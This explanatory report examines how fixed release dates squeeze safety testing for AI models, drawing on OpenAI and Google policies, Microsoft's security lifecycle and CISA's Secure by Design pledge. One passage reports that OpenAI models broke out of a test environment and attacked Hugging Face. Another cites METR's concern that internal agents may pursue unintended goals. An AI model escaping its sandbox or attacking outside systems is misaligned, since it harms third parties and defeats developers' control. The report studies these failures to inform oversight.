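# How Release Deadlines Shape Which Safety Measures Ship in AI Products

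## How release dates and safety work interact

Companies that make AI products, such as chatbots, coding agents and the large models that run them, have to fit both development and safety work in before the planned release date. A safety measure is anything a company does to reduce harm from a product, such as running a test, changing the training, adding a filter, choosing secure default settings, limiting access or publishing a report. If development runs late and the release date doesn't move, the company ships some measures with the product, scales back others or delays them by months, and drops the rest. Ordinary software had the same problem for decades, because sellers often did better by selling first and fixing later.

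Outsiders seldom see a launch schedule, so they rely on companies' policies and postmortems (written accounts of what went wrong and why), journalists who quote unnamed staff, court filings, and researchers who interview the people who do the work. A company's policy shows what it has promised to do before a launch, but much less about what happened in a particular week.

### From training to launch

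A research team first trains an AI model on a very large body of text, code and images, then adjusts its behaviour with worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Some safety work happens at this stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a public report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, lists filtering of the training data among the safety measures and describes automated and human tests run throughout training.

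The research team hands over a release candidate, the version that customers will get unless a check stops it. The testing window is the time between that handover and the release date.

Safety staff then test the candidate. Red teams do part of this work, attacking the model to find its weaknesses; at Google, they are separate from the team that built the model. Outside organisations, called external evaluators, may test it too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's written policy on dangerous abilities, puts automated tests first in its April 2025 version. Staff run these tests on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review board, which may then ask for slower evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

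If tests reveal a fault, someone has to fix it and test again. The model team does this when the fix requires more training, and product engineers do it when the fix is a change to a filter or a setting.

At OpenAI, the advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch and can do so without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. The board of directors can reverse the decision. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, the board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, and applications that use those models also have launch reviews, according to Google (2026).

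Reviewers need time to consider test results before a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to publish roughly how long their safety teams had to do this, and treats a few hours or days as a sign that the review was rushed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a European Commission framework that also requires companies to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with the release.

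Product, engineering and communications staff run the launch. Companies keep changing a model after launch, and an update may get a lighter check than the original did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at moments such as the release of an updated model, separate from any full risk assessment.

### Blocking checks and tracking evaluations

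A blocking check is a test or review whose failure stops the release. A tracking evaluation is a test whose result the company records but which cannot by itself stop the release. The difference matters most when time is short, because a team that fails a blocking check has to fix the fault or move the date, while a team with a bad tracking score can continue with the release.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro seems to include examples of both. For child safety, the model met "required launch thresholds" that expert teams had drawn up. For the automated content-safety tests, Google DeepMind names no score that would have held back the release. The new model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on text but slightly worse on images (by 3.1%) and across multiple languages (by 0.2%). Google released it after staff read the flagged answers and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not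 egregious.

Many tests fall between the two. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, and when a model crosses one, the advisory group makes a judgement based on all the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro met a similar alert threshold in cybersecurity. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

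Even a rule that blocks a release can depend on someone's judgement. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But under the Preparedness Framework, the executive who decides on the launch also decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

### The arithmetic of a fixed date

In a hypothetical project, a team has 26 weeks until a fixed launch date, with 20 for building and 6 for testing. One round of tests takes a week, and fixing a fault and retesting it takes three. The team tests in week 21, finds a fault, and has a working fix by the end of week 24. The two weeks left are not enough for a second fix.

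Now suppose that building runs four weeks late. Testing starts in week 25 and reveals the fault with only one week left before launch. The fix takes three weeks, so unless somebody postpones the launch, the company releases the product with a fault it knows about.

A testing window of W weeks (at least 1) has room for (W − 1) ÷ 3 consecutive fixes, rounded down.

| Building runs late by | Testing window | What fits |
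|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 6 weeks | One round of tests, one fix, 2 weeks to spare |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | One round of tests, one fix |
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | One round of tests, no fix |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | One round of tests, no fix |
| 6 weeks | None | Nothing |

A four-week delay is a fifth of the building time but two thirds of the testing time. The loss also happens in steps. The first two weeks of delay use up only the team's slack, but the third leaves no time for the fix.

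Real projects are more flexible than this. Teams can fix several faults at once, and they can start testing before development ends, as Google does. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a danger threshold, and expects that most launches may need few new safeguards. But early tests examine an early version of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that evaluators end up testing something too different from what customers get.

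The same paper suggests that the illustration is too optimistic in assuming that one week of testing is enough to find the fault. Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators given one to three weeks can often identify only obvious weaknesses, and usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Windows of that length are convenient for developers with a deadline to meet. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, but a window that long may delay a release. A late build therefore leaves less time both to find faults and to fix them.

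### Which measures fit into a short window

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper, lists what a regulator could require when a model's test results are bad: more tests, more safeguards around the deployed model, or more training with different data. These take very different amounts of time. The measures below are typical of those that OpenAI and Google list. The last column is an inference from how each measure works.

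| Safety measure | What the team changes | What it then has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | What the model learns from | Much or all of the training, then the tests |
| Training the model to refuse | The model itself | A round of training, then tests of the new version |
| Redesigning what an AI agent can reach | The system around the model | Engineering work, then tests of the whole system |
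| Instructions to the model | Text that accompanies each conversation | Tests of behaviour under the new text |
| Filter on requests and answers | Separate software | Tests of the filter |
| Access limits | Rules on who may use the model, and how much | Checks that the rules hold |

If the team in the illustration could add and test a filter in one week, the filter would still fit after the four-week slip, when retraining would not. In real launches, a short window should therefore favour measures that a company can add at the end (filters, instructions, access limits) over those that need retraining or redesign. Some measures will miss the date altogether and come as retrofits, which a company adds after it has announced or released the product.

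Even without a deadline, OpenAI's policy also favors less disruptive safety measures. Its advisory group is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

Safety measures added late can still be strong. OpenAI counts monitoring, restricted access and training the model to refuse as ways of showing that it has dealt with a risk, and allows that one of them may be enough. Good monitoring can also take a long time to set up, because it can require investigators and data systems. But late measures leave the underlying model unchanged, so a user who gets around a filter may still have access to the model's full ability. The prediction would be wrong if companies with little time before release regularly retrained their models or moved the release date, or if the simple measures were the ones left out.

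### Launch pressure, ownership gaps and checklist compliance

The people who find a fault, the people who could fix it and the people who promised the release date are usually different. This causes three problems that the arithmetic leaves out because it treats a company as one person.

Launch pressure is the push to release a product on the promised date even though safety work is unfinished. For example, a restaurant owner whose opening night is sold out might refuse an electrician's request for two more days and tell the staff to avoid one of the sockets. In an AI company, the pressure may come from a scheduled event, investors or a rival's launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid a meaningful increase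 in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

An ownership gap is a risk that no team with authority over the release is responsible for. In AI companies, these gaps often occur between the product team and the safety or security team, and a risk can go unaddressed because each team assumes the other is handling it.

One possible example is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and passed its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for each area all report to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that the work is divided by subject.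 This division would leave a gap only if some risk fell between the subjects or the owners had no say over a release, and Constantin's article identifies neither problem.

Checklist compliance means completing a required form or step without reducing the risk it was meant to catch. For example, an inspector might tick "smoke alarm fitted" without testing the alarm and miss that it has no battery. A short window before release encourages this because the form may take an hour and the repair a month. Checklist compliance also makes the other two problems harder to see, because a completed checklist looks the same whether or not anyone did the work.

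### The case for releasing on time

People who defend early release argue first that no test team can imitate millions of users, and that real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw those abilities out. The company argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for many manipulation risks, such as covert influence campaigns. Google also reviews usage logs, user feedback and social media after a launch to find misuse and ways to improve its models.

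Staged release is an older version of the idea. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 over nine months, starting with less powerful versions. The forum post *Staged release* explains that the intervals are meant for noticing problems early enough to fix them or to inform the full release.

This argument is strongest where a company can see the harm and undo it. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment as one of the factors that affect when to test. When a company learns of a fault from its users, the fault may already have harmed them.

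Delaying a release makes users wait for a product that could help them, and if the new model behaves better than the old one, they also have to use the old one for longer. Gemini 3 Pro improved on its predecessor by 10.4% in Google's automated text-safety test, and postponing its release would have delayed that improvement for users. How much this matters depends on whether the new model also brings new dangers, which the unfinished tests were meant to determine.

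A release date also forces teams to decide when to stop, since without one a safety team can always ask for another test and a product team can always add another feature. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes checking a system, which ends if somebody has specified the review in advance, from understanding it, which may never end. But when the date arrives before the review is complete, the easiest decision is to launch. The paper therefore proposes that laboratories publish how long each new generation of system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They would also commit beforehand to a rule on what must be complete before the next major step. If a laboratory trains or releases a new generation while serious questions about the last one remain open, it builds up what the paper calls review debt.

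### Harm before the release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that safety checks just before launch come too late for some of the dangers of powerful models. Thieves can steal a model while it is still in the laboratory, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent working inside the company can pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly even during training. METR recommends testing before wide internal use, forecasting abilities before training, and stronger security and monitoring throughout. It still considers pre-release tests probably necessary but insufficient.

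OpenAI moved in this direction in August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as its developers intend, and it planned to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring safeguards in training and deployment together. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Training runs also have schedules, so a check that must finish before a run begins can face the same deadline pressure as a check before a launch.

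## Software security before AI: Microsoft's 2002 halt and the Secure by Design pledge

In 2002 Microsoft stopped normal work on Windows to look for security flaws, and it later required security work for most of its products. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to improve security across the software industry with its voluntary Secure by Design pledge. Unlike Microsoft's executives, who could move their own release dates, CISA could only ask companies to make improvements.

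### The halt

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001. Only months later, a major vulnerability came to light in one of its networking features, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014). Customers were already unhappy about earlier security failures.

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining security vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then the company's chairman. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates took home a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written, and read it by the following Monday. A few days later another executive, Craig Mundie, proposed that the company concentrate on security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates sent the Trustworthy Computing memo to staff in January 2002.

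The halt followed within weeks. Microsoft called it a "security push" and soon ran pushes for other products. According to *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), everyone on a product team took security training, including the people who wrote the documentation. The engineers then worked out how an attacker might get in, reread the code and attacked the software themselves.

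Windows Server 2003 was nearly complete by then. Its features were in place, and users were testing it or about to. Lipner and Howard call it a "historical accident" that the order to look for flaws came at that stage. The push therefore squeezed work that should have begun with the design into a short period.

Lipner and Howard write that the security pushes had a significant impact on teams' plans, resources and schedules, and would have been much harder without active support from top management. They also maintain that the benefits of more secure software, such as fewer patches and happier customers, outweigh the costs, but they give no figures for either. Management's support probably mattered most, because a product manager who lost weeks to a push was following the chairman's orders and did not have to defend the delay.

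### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft then spread the same work over the whole life of a product and called this the Security Development Lifecycle. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Steve Lipner, who ran the company's security engineering strategy, recalled that senior leaders had authorised it a little less than eight years earlier, which puts the decision in about 2004.

By March 2005 the process was becoming mandatory for any software that would handle personal or sensitive information, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. A game for very young children would be exempt. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the rule covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped and that Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had ordered it.

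| Stage | What the product team does about security |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Gets an adviser from the central security team, sets security goals and puts the work into the schedule |
| Design | Lists what an attacker could reach, models the threats to each component and sets any extra conditions for release |
| Implementation | Follows coding standards, scans the code with automated tools, feeds the software malformed inputs ("fuzzing") and reviews the code by hand |
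| Verification | Holds a security push on the nearly finished product, including old code carried over from earlier versions |
| Release | Goes through a Final Security Review by the central security team |
| Support | Responds to reported flaws, works out what caused them and changes the process if necessary |

Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable step. For each component, engineers list what needs protecting, how someone could get at it, and how likely an attack is, then choose countermeasures. Reviewers and testers use the results to decide where to look. Threat modelling also keeps some flaws out of the code, so a count of the bugs a team fixed understates how much it helped.

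The security team thought less of penetration testing, in which staff attack a finished product to find its weak points. Lipner and Howard treat it as a way to judge whether software is ready, but a poor way to make it secure. If testers find many flaws at the end, an earlier stage has failed, and the team should revisit that stage as well as fix the flaws. With two weeks left before release, though, a team can more easily fix ten flaws one by one than redo its threat models.

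During the design stage, a team could also set its own condition that would block release until it was met. In Lipner and Howard's example, the team building a new version of a heavily attacked product might decide not to release it until a certain period had passed without outsiders reporting a flaw that the team had not already found and removed. The team would adopt this condition months before launch, before anyone was under pressure to waive it.

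### The Final Security Review

The central security team begins the Final Security Review two to six months before the software is complete. By then the product must be stable, with few changes remaining other than security fixes. Even two months is about twice the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice for AI.

The product team first fills in a questionnaire, and a reviewer interviews its members. The reviewers then recheck bugs that the team first marked as security problems and later reclassified as harmless, in case somebody dismissed a real one. They also check whether flaws recently found in similar software affect this product. For a major release, they add penetration testing, sometimes with outside contractors.

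No covered product could ship without this review, but Lipner and Howard write that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". Reviewers told the product team and top management how well the software overall was likely to withstand attack, so managers still decided whether to release it, as they do at OpenAI.

Microsoft first used the review in late 2002 and early 2003, just before releasing Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard report that it significantly affected the product's default configuration, meaning which features are switched on when a customer installs it. This fits the prediction that late checks mostly lead to quick changes, such as switching a feature off. The change may still have been worthwhile. In the two years after release, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for the product's web server, for a flaw in a component that customers had to choose to install.

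### What the bulletin counts show

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw in a released product. To measure the effect of the new process, Lipner and Howard compared Windows 2000, built without it, with Windows Server 2003, which had been through most of it. Naraine reports 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, or 61% fewer. Bulletins for all Microsoft products also fell, from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004.

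These numbers are weak evidence that the process caused the improvement. The two systems came out about three years apart and differed in many ways besides the security work. Lipner and Howard had no similar product that skipped the process over the same period, so nobody can tell how far the count would have fallen without it. The company-wide totals mix products that had been through the process with others that had not.

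The number of bulletins also depends on how hard people look for flaws, since each bulletin records a flaw that somebody found. Lipner himself told eWeek that the process had "driven security researchers to look elsewhere". He meant this as praise, since people give up on software that is hard to break. But if researchers moved on for any reason, there would be fewer bulletins even if the same number of flaws remained.

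Microsoft made similar comparisons for its database and email servers, counting bulletins for equal periods before and after an update that included the results of a security push. This avoided the difficulty of comparing different products, but people may find the easiest flaws in a product's first years, leaving fewer for later. Comparisons that start from a bad period also tend to make Microsoft look better, and a bad period led to the pushes.

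Lipner and Howard acknowledged some of these limits, writing that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims and that the samples were small and the periods short. Yet their conclusion credits the process with "significant improvements", which is more confident than that caution allows. Five years later, Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010) linked to an interview with Lipner under the headline "Don't judge Microsoft security by the number of Patch Tuesday bulletins". Lipner summarized the benefit by saying that newer products had fewer exploitable vulnerabilities and that attackers found the remaining ones harder to use.

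The 2005 paper also contains better evidence that has had less attention. While Microsoft was preparing a large update to Windows XP, outside researchers reported flaws in earlier versions of Windows. Microsoft checked those flaws against changes it had already planned for the update but not yet announced, and found that the changes would eliminate a significant number of the flaws. This is closer to a real test, because the engineers could not have designed the changes to fit reports they had not seen. However, Microsoft did the checking itself, and the paper does not give the number of reports it checked.

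### Why a seller might release early

Microsoft's process made it harder for one company to release insecure software, but it did not change sellers' reasons for releasing early. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled those reasons mathematically in *Sell First, Fix Later*, a version of which appeared in *Management Science* in 2006.

In the model, a software company chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. More testing means fewer bugs but delays sales. The important feature is that a patch, once written, costs almost the same to send to a million customers as to a thousand.

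As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a product has 37 bugs and that testers would find all of them in four months, finding fewer each month. Any bug left at release costs $10,000 to patch later, however many customers there are. The company earns $2 a month from each customer and loses that income for every month it delays the release.

| Extra month of testing | Bugs removed | Patching cost avoided | Income lost with 20,000 customers | Income lost with 80,000 customers |
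|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Second | 10 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Third | 5 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Fourth | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |

With 20,000 customers, the company tests for three months and releases the product with 2 bugs. With 80,000, it tests for one month and releases it with 17. The product and the testers are the same, and only the size of the market has changed. In general, the company keeps testing for as long as

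b × F > N × v

where b is the number of bugs that another month would remove, F the cost of patching one bug, N the number of customers and v the monthly income from each. The left side does not contain N, so a bigger market increases only the cost of waiting.

The maker of a physical product, such as a washing machine, has to repair every machine. If a repair costs r per machine, the rule becomes b × r × N > N × v, and N cancels out. With r at 50 cents, the maker tests for three months whether it has 20,000 customers or 80,000. The journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* draws the same contrast, with market size playing no role in the quality of physical goods but a larger market encouraging an earlier and buggier software release. At comparable costs, the software company also spends more on support after the sale.

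Arora and colleagues find that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In the invented example, suppose a month's use is worth $6 to each of 20,000 customers, who each pay the company $2 of that. A month's delay then costs society $120,000, but the company counts only the $40,000 it loses itself. It therefore waits three months, although society would be better off with one month of testing and 17 bugs. On this reasoning, a regulator who forced the monopolist to test longer would make matters worse.

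When Arora and colleagues added a competitor to the 2003 model, the company offering customers more value always released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it sooner and got better support afterwards. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) models customers' error reports, which lower the cost of finding bugs after an early release.

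Whether any of this applies to security depends mostly on who suffers from a flaw. A bug that crashes a spreadsheet annoys the person who bought it, and that person may pay less for the next version. An attacker who takes over a computer can use it to attack people who never bought the software. If each bug in the example also does $60,000 of harm to outsiders, even the fourth month of testing is worthwhile for society, because it prevents $140,000 of costs and the delay costs only $120,000. The company, a monopolist, still stops after three months, so it now releases too early rather than too late.

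Zabierek and Lord (2026), who ran CISA's campaign, start from this second picture. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, they argue that the software industry's incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety" and leave the burden with the people least able to carry it. They offer no model or measurements to support this. But patches help only the customers who install them, and the cost of installing them does grow with the number of customers, even though the seller doesn't pay it.

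### Deadlines that nobody planned

In the model, an early release is a calculated decision, but research on software teams suggests that much time pressure begins as a mistake. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review of 102 papers by researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland, concluded that time pressure usually comes from errors in estimating project costs. Studies most often detected its effects during quality assurance, when teams test their work.

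This is consistent with a fixed date reducing the time left for quality assurance. But researchers may also find effects there most often because defects are easy to count, so the evidence is weaker than it seems.

The review found that tight deadlines do more damage to algorithmic tasks. It also found that the effects of time pressure depend partly on what people know, which gives some support to Microsoft's decision to begin each push with training. Its conclusions cover software quality in general, but security may suffer more. A team in a hurry has a reason to leave security until last, because a security hole can go unnoticed for years while a missing feature is obvious on the day of release. An experiment could test this directly by giving similar developers the same task with different deadlines and counting the security flaws in their code.

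### The Secure by Design pledge

Secure by design means building security into a product from the start and turning it on by default, so that customers do not have to add it. Microsoft used the phrase for its own principles two decades before CISA, the agency that helps protect American government networks and critical infrastructure, began a campaign under that name in 2023. CISA launched a pledge for software companies on 8 May 2024.

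CISA announced 68 signers that day, and six months later there were 248. A later version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies, and by July 2026 the list had grown to 367, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Bright Defense sells security reviews to companies that buy software, so it benefits if the pledge seems important, but it took the number from CISA's public list.

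Each signer promises a good-faith effort towards seven goals in the year after it signs. The pledge covers business software and cloud services but not consumer products. The goals in the table and the examples of evidence a company could offer come from CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*.

| Goal | What could count as progress |
|---|---|
| More customers using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) | Adoption figures, a blog post, or work on industry standards |
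| Fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product | A blog post on how the company is moving away from them |
| Fewer flaws of at least one common class | A blog post, or a published plan for removing that class |
| More customers installing security patches | Figures on installation, or a blog post on steps taken |
| A policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws | The published policy |
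| Complete and timely public records of flaws | Records that identify the product and the type of flaw |
| Better evidence for customers of any break-in | A policy on activity logs, or a plan for improving them |

### Why signers could hardly fail

CISA asked for "measurable progress" on these goals and left each company to decide how to show it. A signer can start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest, and it can choose which class of flaw to reduce. If it has already met a goal, it can describe how. If it makes no progress, CISA encourages it to explain privately what it tried and what got in the way.

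For most of the pledge's goals, a company could do a small amount of work, write a blog post and truthfully report progress. The clearest exception is the policy on outside testing, which a company either publishes within the year or doesn't. CISA states that the pledge is not legally binding and that the agency does not enforce or verify it.

Some of this looseness was reasonable. Signers ranged from small firms to the largest cloud providers, and no single target would have suited them all. CISA also warned that the number of flaws a company reported might rise for a while as it searched harder and disclosed more, and that this could be a sign of success. The bulletin counts that Microsoft published in 2005 could mislead for the same reason.

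### How many signers reported progress

In an interview in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, Jack Cable, who helped lead the campaign at CISA, estimated after six months that "maybe 15 or so" reports showed concrete and measurable progress. Fifteen companies would be 6% of the 248 signers at the time. The low share shows a slow start rather than broken promises, because no signer had yet reached its deadline.

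A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* made after the first deadline, which includes Microsoft's account of its first year, links to reports from only ten companies. The list is incomplete. It omits Tenable, Trend Micro and Vanta, which Bugcrowd, a security company that signed the pledge, praised for sharing their progress publicly. But even if several times as many companies had published reports, most signers would still not have done so.

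Bugcrowd complained that many signers had shown no public progress after six months and warned that the pledge could become "another checkbox exercise". It wanted CISA to publish an annual progress report and suggested that purchasing rules or regulation might be necessary. Bugcrowd sells services that help companies meet one of the pledge's seven goals, so stricter enforcement could bring it customers.

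The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* gives the clearest breakdown by goal, based entirely on what five large signers reported about themselves.

After six months, Okta, which sells login systems, had completed three of the seven goals (default passwords, a policy for outside testers and fuller records of flaws) and was still working on the other four. Fortinet, which makes security equipment, had met the same three before it signed. Sophos, another security company, reported meeting the core requirements of all seven, but according to Bright Defense, Sophos acknowledged in July 2025 that it had not fully achieved every goal.

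The companies first met the goals they could largely complete on their own, by publishing a policy, filling in a record or changing how a product sets its first password. Okta's four unfinished goals involved persuading customers to change their habits, adding new logs or removing a whole class of flaw from existing code. The quicker measures came first here too, though two companies are too few to establish a ranking.

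### Whether the pledge changed anything

The Record asked Cable whether CISA would remove companies that signed the pledge for publicity and then did little. Cable replied that it would not "necessarily" do so, because customers and the public should be able to see who had followed through. CISA was preparing the web page of progress reports to show this, including which companies had reported nothing. It also planned to find an independent organisation to judge the results, because it did not want to both run the pledge and decide who had met it.

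This makes some sense, because a company that CISA had removed from the list would look the same as one that had never signed. But the method works only if buyers check the list, and a buyer who sees a company among the signers may not investigate further.

Cable's main defence was that the pledge helped companies make gradual improvements faster, and that nobody expected them to transform overnight. The companies' own examples partly support this. After signing, Fortinet turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and reported a measurable rise in the number of customers installing patches, but did not give the figure. Okta found gaps in its default settings while preparing to sign. Its customers' administrators were using multi-factor authentication in 91% of cases, and it set a target of 100%.

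Other examples are harder to credit to the pledge. Amazon's cloud business reported that nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in multi-factor authentication for the first time, but it counted from April 2024, before the pledge existed. It also considered itself "well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed. Microsoft was already running its own security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. To show that the pledge sped up security improvements, someone would have to compare signers with similar companies that did not sign. Even that comparison could mislead, because the companies keenest to improve security may have been the most likely to sign.

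### The programme in 2026

CISA's campaign lost its leaders early in 2025. Cable left in January, and Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord announced in April that they were accepting the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's future was in doubt. CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches would "evolve" but that its commitment to the principles remained steadfast. By July, Zabierek and Lord had moved to the Institute for Security and Technology to continue the work, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*.

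The pledge is still open, and companies have continued to sign it. Cable had planned to make it tougher in its second year by requiring companies to give up some of the practices CISA considers most dangerous. In July 2026 it still had the original seven goals and was voluntary.

CISA has continued to make the underlying argument with fewer staff. In September 2026, it again called on software makers to remove recurring kinds of flaw at the source (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). The agency published its strategy for the next four years in October, when *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described it as still recovering from major workforce cuts.

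Zabierek and Lord launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit, on 9 November 2026. They plan to measure the state of software security and press for incentives that make companies responsible for it. They point out that AI systems are now finding many years-old defects in released software. These defects, they say, belong to the same classes that topped the lists 20 years ago, when Microsoft was making its lifecycle mandatory. If attackers can find old flaws faster than customers can install patches, selling software first and fixing it later becomes more dangerous for its users.

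## OpenAI's review boards and the launches of GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Microsoft's Final Security Review covered software Microsoft had built itself. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI, partners since 2019, set up a joint review for OpenAI's most powerful models, which both companies planned to release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without completing that review. In May 2024 OpenAI reviewed a later model, GPT-4o, before launching it, but fitted the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week.

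### The Deployment Safety Board

The two companies called their joint body the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described its work in a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or built into another product. Staff prepared documents for the board on the risks they had found and what they had done about them, including the results of adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also included a search for previously unknown abilities in the model.

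Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, with its filters and other safeguards in place. A model bound for Bing therefore went through two reviews, and Microsoft alone controlled the second. Microsoft's description of the joint board does not cover what would happen if OpenAI objected to a release that Microsoft wanted.

### The release in India

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI in The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without users knowing and without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

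The decision was Microsoft's, because Bing was its product. OpenAI had built the model and had a say on the joint board, but once Microsoft had a working copy, OpenAI's advice evidently could not stop the test. The review was supposed to be able to block the test, but it failed to because Microsoft wanted to go ahead and also controlled the launch.

None of these accounts mentions a date Microsoft was trying to meet, so the episode is better evidence of how a company can bypass a review than of how deadlines affect reviews.

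OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body from the Deployment Safety Board, learned of the test by accident. According to the New Yorker, as quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the commentator thezvi, an employee pulled aside the director Tasha McCauley as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Chief executive Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

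*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes the same omission and adds another. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, as Farrow and Marantz did in part, so the two accounts are not fully independent. If the accounts are right, the directors could not have stepped in, because they did not know that anyone had skipped a review.

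In its 2023 statement, Microsoft told the British government that it had used the joint review for several frontier models, "including GPT-4". This could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test. But Microsoft did not mention in its description of the process that it had already made an exception to it.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce GPT-4's inaccurate and strange answers in Bing, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead with the integration. Microsoft's listed safeguards for the Bing chatbot include filters, written instructions to the model, a gradual release and a limit on conversation length. A company can add all of these without retraining the model, although Microsoft also reports testing the model and the product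 extensively before the limited preview.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

The Indian test came up in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued OpenAI, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* explains. Musk's lawyers called former staff and directors to show that the company had put products ahead of safety.

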